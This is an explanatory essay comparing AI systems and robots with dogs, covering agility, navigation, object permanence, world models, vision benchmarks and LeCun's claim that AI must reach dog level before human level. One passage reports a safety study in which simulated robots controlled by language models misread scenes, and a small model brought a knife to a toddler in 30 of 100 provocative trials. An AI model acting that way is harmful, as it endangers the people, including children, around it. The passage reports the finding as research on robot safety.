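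Results on rough ground are harder to summarise because researchers choose their own obstacles. With the method in *Acrobotics* (2025), a robot succeeded about 90% of the time on nearly every type of obstacle at close to the greatest difficulty it had trained on. The exception was climbing up, which it did well only to about 75 centimetres, the height of its hips. A robot trained by an older method sometimes scored better at getting down from boxes and stairs, but it tended to jump or fall off and survive the landing, which would count as success if only survival were scored.

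### Finding the way and remembering what is hidden

Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory that lets researchers test programs the way psychologists test animals. The program moves through a walled arena to find food, sometimes by going around a barrier or searching after the food has disappeared from view. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that the arena's designers began with tasks many animals can solve and left out others as too complex for the AI of the time. More than 60 entrants competed on the first version. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) reports that the full set has 900 tasks, which cover detours, spatial inference, hidden objects, and cause and effect.

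Dogs can't take the test in this form because it happens on a screen, so researchers have compared AI programs with children instead. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's programs. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation. The children did much better at detours, at working out where food must be by ruling out other places, and at remembering that a hidden object still exists. Both were poor at using tools. In the 2024 paper, language models controlling the action with no special training could do some of the tasks but again did worse than children. Those models are now two years old, and a child of six is a higher standard than a dog.

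*Object permanence* is the knowledge that hidden objects still exist. Dogs have shown it in simple cases by searching behind the right box minutes after an object disappeared there. They mostly fail a harder test, in which the object moves while hidden inside a container.

Machines can learn something similar from video. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested a model that had learned by predicting compressed descriptions of the missing parts of ordinary videos, rather than every pixel. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and checked which clip it predicted worse. This was the impossible clip 98% of the time on one set of pairs, but less often on others. Language models that could process video scored close to chance. A version of the Meta model trained on only a week of video still did better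 than chance, so this ability doesn't seem to need a special built-in part.

This is an example of a *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. Later in 2025 Meta trained a larger one on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts. Dogs drop their food less often than that, but they don't have hands, so the two are difficult to compare.

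A machine with a map and satellite positioning can already navigate across a country more reliably than any dog. Navigation is harder for it in places it has no map of, where it has to recognise what it sees.

### Learning from few trials and reading people

A border collie named Rico knew the names of about 200 objects. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues put an unfamiliar object among familiar ones and asked him for it by a name he had never heard. He brought the right object 7 times out of 10, presumably by ruling out the others.

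The Barkour robot learned much more slowly. Caluwaerts and colleagues trained the single program for the whole course on about 17,600 simulated runs collected from the specialised programs. The program did nearly as well with a tenth as many runs, but it did poorly with a hundredth, about 176. When they tried training one program for everything from scratch, the robot managed the poles but couldn't climb the ramp or make the jump.

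Large general-purpose models have changed this comparison because they start with so much knowledge. Eight solved examples were enough to change how PaLM approached a word problem, and something similar now happens with robots. In an experiment by Anthropic in August 2025, teams of employees who weren't robotics experts tried to make an off-the-shelf robot dog do various tasks. The company's best model at the time couldn't work out how to connect to the robot without help. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test in *Project Fetch* with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Working alone, it did everything the teams had managed, and did it about 20 times faster than the fastest team. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics. The test also measured skill at operating a robot dog, which is a human skill rather than a dog's.

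Dogs are unusually good at reading people, and will follow a pointing finger to hidden food. Nobody seems to have given a robot and a dog the same set of tests for this, but *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* offers some evidence about machines. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often misinterpreted their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were meant to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't show how often a household robot would do it. But the model did much better when a person had already described the scene in words, which suggests that much of the problem was perceiving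 the scene rather than choosing how to treat a toddler.

### What machines could do by late 2026

Meanwhile, AI had become very good at work that no dog can do. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

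| Ability | When machines reached it |
|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 |
| Fluent conversation on most subjects | 2022 |
| Finishing a small dog agility course, slowly | 2023 |
| Running 100 metres faster than any human | 2026 |
| Helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis | 2026 |
| A dog's whole range of abilities | Not yet |

Ordinary work is a better measure of human-level AI than famous theorems, because it includes many more kinds of task. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so the model still fell short on most of the projects. Epoch AI also tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and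 none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The mistakes that remain are often simple. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote the 544 questions of *Humanity's First Exam* to be easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only about 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models tested, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

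At least one model had already got each of the questions wrong before they were chosen, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy things in general. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in models' vision. It has 2,876 questions in seven categories, from reading text in images to following moving objects, and its authors checked that people find them easy.

Neither test is evidence that the models see worse than a dog, because both compare machines with people. A dog can't count mugs or read a neon sign, and many of the questions depend on knowing what the words mean. The results do fit the view that seeing is hard for machines, as Moravec and Brooks expected.

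### LeCun's claim

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the view that AI must reach dog level before human level. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made most of his remarks comparing AI with cats and dogs. On 5 February 2023 he wrote that before human-level AI "we will have to reach Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI", and added, "We are nowhere near that." He thought a house cat had "way more common sense and understanding of the world than any LLM" (large language model). Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* reproduces the post.

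He repeated the point at the Viva Tech conference in Paris in June 2023. TheWrap quotes him as saying that something big was missing to reach "not just human level intelligence, but even dog intelligence". According to Citi Newsroom, his example was that AI could pass the bar exam but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes. Loading a dishwasher is a good example of a physical task that people find easy, but dogs can't do it either, so a machine that failed at it might still be at dog level.

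Late in 2023 LeCun forecast that cat-level or dog-level AI was likely to arrive years before human-level AI. OODA Loop reports this alongside a prediction by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that AI would be "fairly competitive" with people within five years, to which LeCun replied that Huang had chips to sell.

LeCun's reason is that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language, so a system that learns only from text can't acquire it. He doesn't doubt that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", as the slides in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* put it. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he listed what they need: world models learned from the senses, consistent memory, and the ability to plan actions, possibly in a hierarchy, to reach an objective. The last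 two are close to Minsky's list of 1990. Minsky thought they might separate humans from other mammals, while LeCun wants them in machines that are not yet as intelligent as a cat.

One reply from critics is that LeCun underestimated what text can teach. In a January 2022 interview, he predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions easily. LeCun could say that answering a question about a table is different from coping with a real one, and the case of the toddler and the knife partly supports this. But that claim is weaker than the one he made in the interview.

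A second reply is that "smart" covers many different abilities, as Language Log points out, so there may be no single scale that ranks cats below people. A calculator, for example, isn't cat-level or human-level. If abilities can come in any combination, a machine might do nearly all human mental work and still be worse than a cat at physical skills such as landing on its feet.

Events in 2026 have most strengthened the reply that language models are becoming good at controlling robots. According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, has beaten the best models built specifically for robots at handling objects. Fable 5.2 outperformed most such systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it has also controlled real robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. Anthropic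 says its skills extend to tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Alex Albert, an Anthropic employee quoted in the same post, predicts that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in which general methods with more computing power beat methods built on human insight.

Specialised robots are also improving. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But sorting parts and solving puzzles are human tasks, and a robot can do them well without having a dog's ability to follow a scent through a wood or stay out of a cyclist's way.

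### Two claims about dogs

Nagle and LeCun both treated dog-level AI as a step toward human-level AI, but they made different claims about it. Nagle said that a dog-level machine would be almost human-level, without saying that AI had to reach dog level first. LeCun said that it did have to, which leaves open whether getting from dog level to human level would take two years or fifty.

The claims would also fail in different ways. A dog-level machine that stayed far below human level, even after its builders made it much larger, would refute Nagle. A human-level machine without a dog's abilities would refute LeCun. Neither machine exists yet, so the evidence is only partial:

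| Evidence | Nagle's claim | LeCun's claim |
|---|---|---|
| No robot has a dog's whole range | Untested, since there is no dog-level machine | Consistent with it while human-level AI is also missing |
| AI proves major theorems and completes 41.3% of freelance projects | No direct bearing | Strong evidence against it |
| Leading models misread simple pictures and scenes | No direct bearing | Some evidence for it, if these errors are what keeps AI below human level |
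| General-purpose models beat specialised robot models | No direct bearing | Evidence against it, since language came first and helped with movement |

LeCun can defend his claim by choosing a demanding definition of human-level AI. If the definition includes loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen, a machine needs sight, balance and some sense of how objects behave, and a machine with these would have much of a dog's ability. But this makes the claim close to true by definition. If human-level AI means doing nearly all mental work, the claim is a real prediction, and it looks considerably worse than it did in 2023. A machine that completes two-fifths of freelance projects to a professional standard isn't human-level, but it has come a long way without first matching a dog's abilities.

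The same facts weaken Nagle's claim less, because it starts from a machine nobody has built. But they mean his prediction could come true for a reason that has nothing to do with Eccles or the brains of mammals. Suppose a company builds a convincing robot dog in 2028. Its engineers could connect it to a language model that other people built separately and that already reasons, plans and talks. They might then have something close to a human-level machine within months. To test Nagle's reasoning fairly, the engineers would have to enlarge the robot dog's own network and give it the kind of experience a child has, including people who talk to it.

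### Why language came first

Evolution produced seeing and moving long before language, and children walk before they can argue. Machines developed in the opposite order, largely because they could learn from the enormous amount people have written down of what they think. The base model behind DeepSeek's R1 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, more than 80,000 years. The text includes proofs, plans, arguments and corrections as well as facts, so a model that learns to continue it has to pick up some of the thinking that produced it.

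No animal has anything like this. Evolution therefore had to produce a brain that could learn language before there was any language to learn from, whereas AI developers could start with the language humans had already produced. So the order in which machines gained these abilities is weak evidence of which was harder to evolve.

Text contains much less about the things dogs do well. People can't explain how they keep their balance or recognise a face, as Minsky remarked of walking, so they haven't written it down. Robots have no equivalent of the internet, so someone has to collect their experience with real machines, which are slow and break, or produce it in a simulator, which is never quite accurate. Tao and colleagues note that programs that make a simulated robot run fast often do much worse on a real one, partly because simulators model a foot hitting the ground poorly. Running probably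 improved before most other dog abilities because a simulator can handle legs and flat ground fairly well, while a family with a toddler is much harder to simulate.

Results are easier to mark for tasks done in words, too. A program can check a proof or the answer to a competition problem in moments, which made it practical to train reasoning models by trial and error. Caluwaerts and colleagues needed about 24 hours of running time and 60 kilometres of movement for some 3,600 attempts at their course. Defining a correct answer is harder still for much of what a dog does, such as noticing that its owner is upset.

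In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received from text. The figure depends heavily on how much information he assigns to each fibre of the optic nerve, and most of what an eye receives is nearly the same from one moment to the next. Children born blind still learn to reason and talk, though they have touch, hearing and a body to move around in. A language model has none of these unless somebody connects it to a robot.
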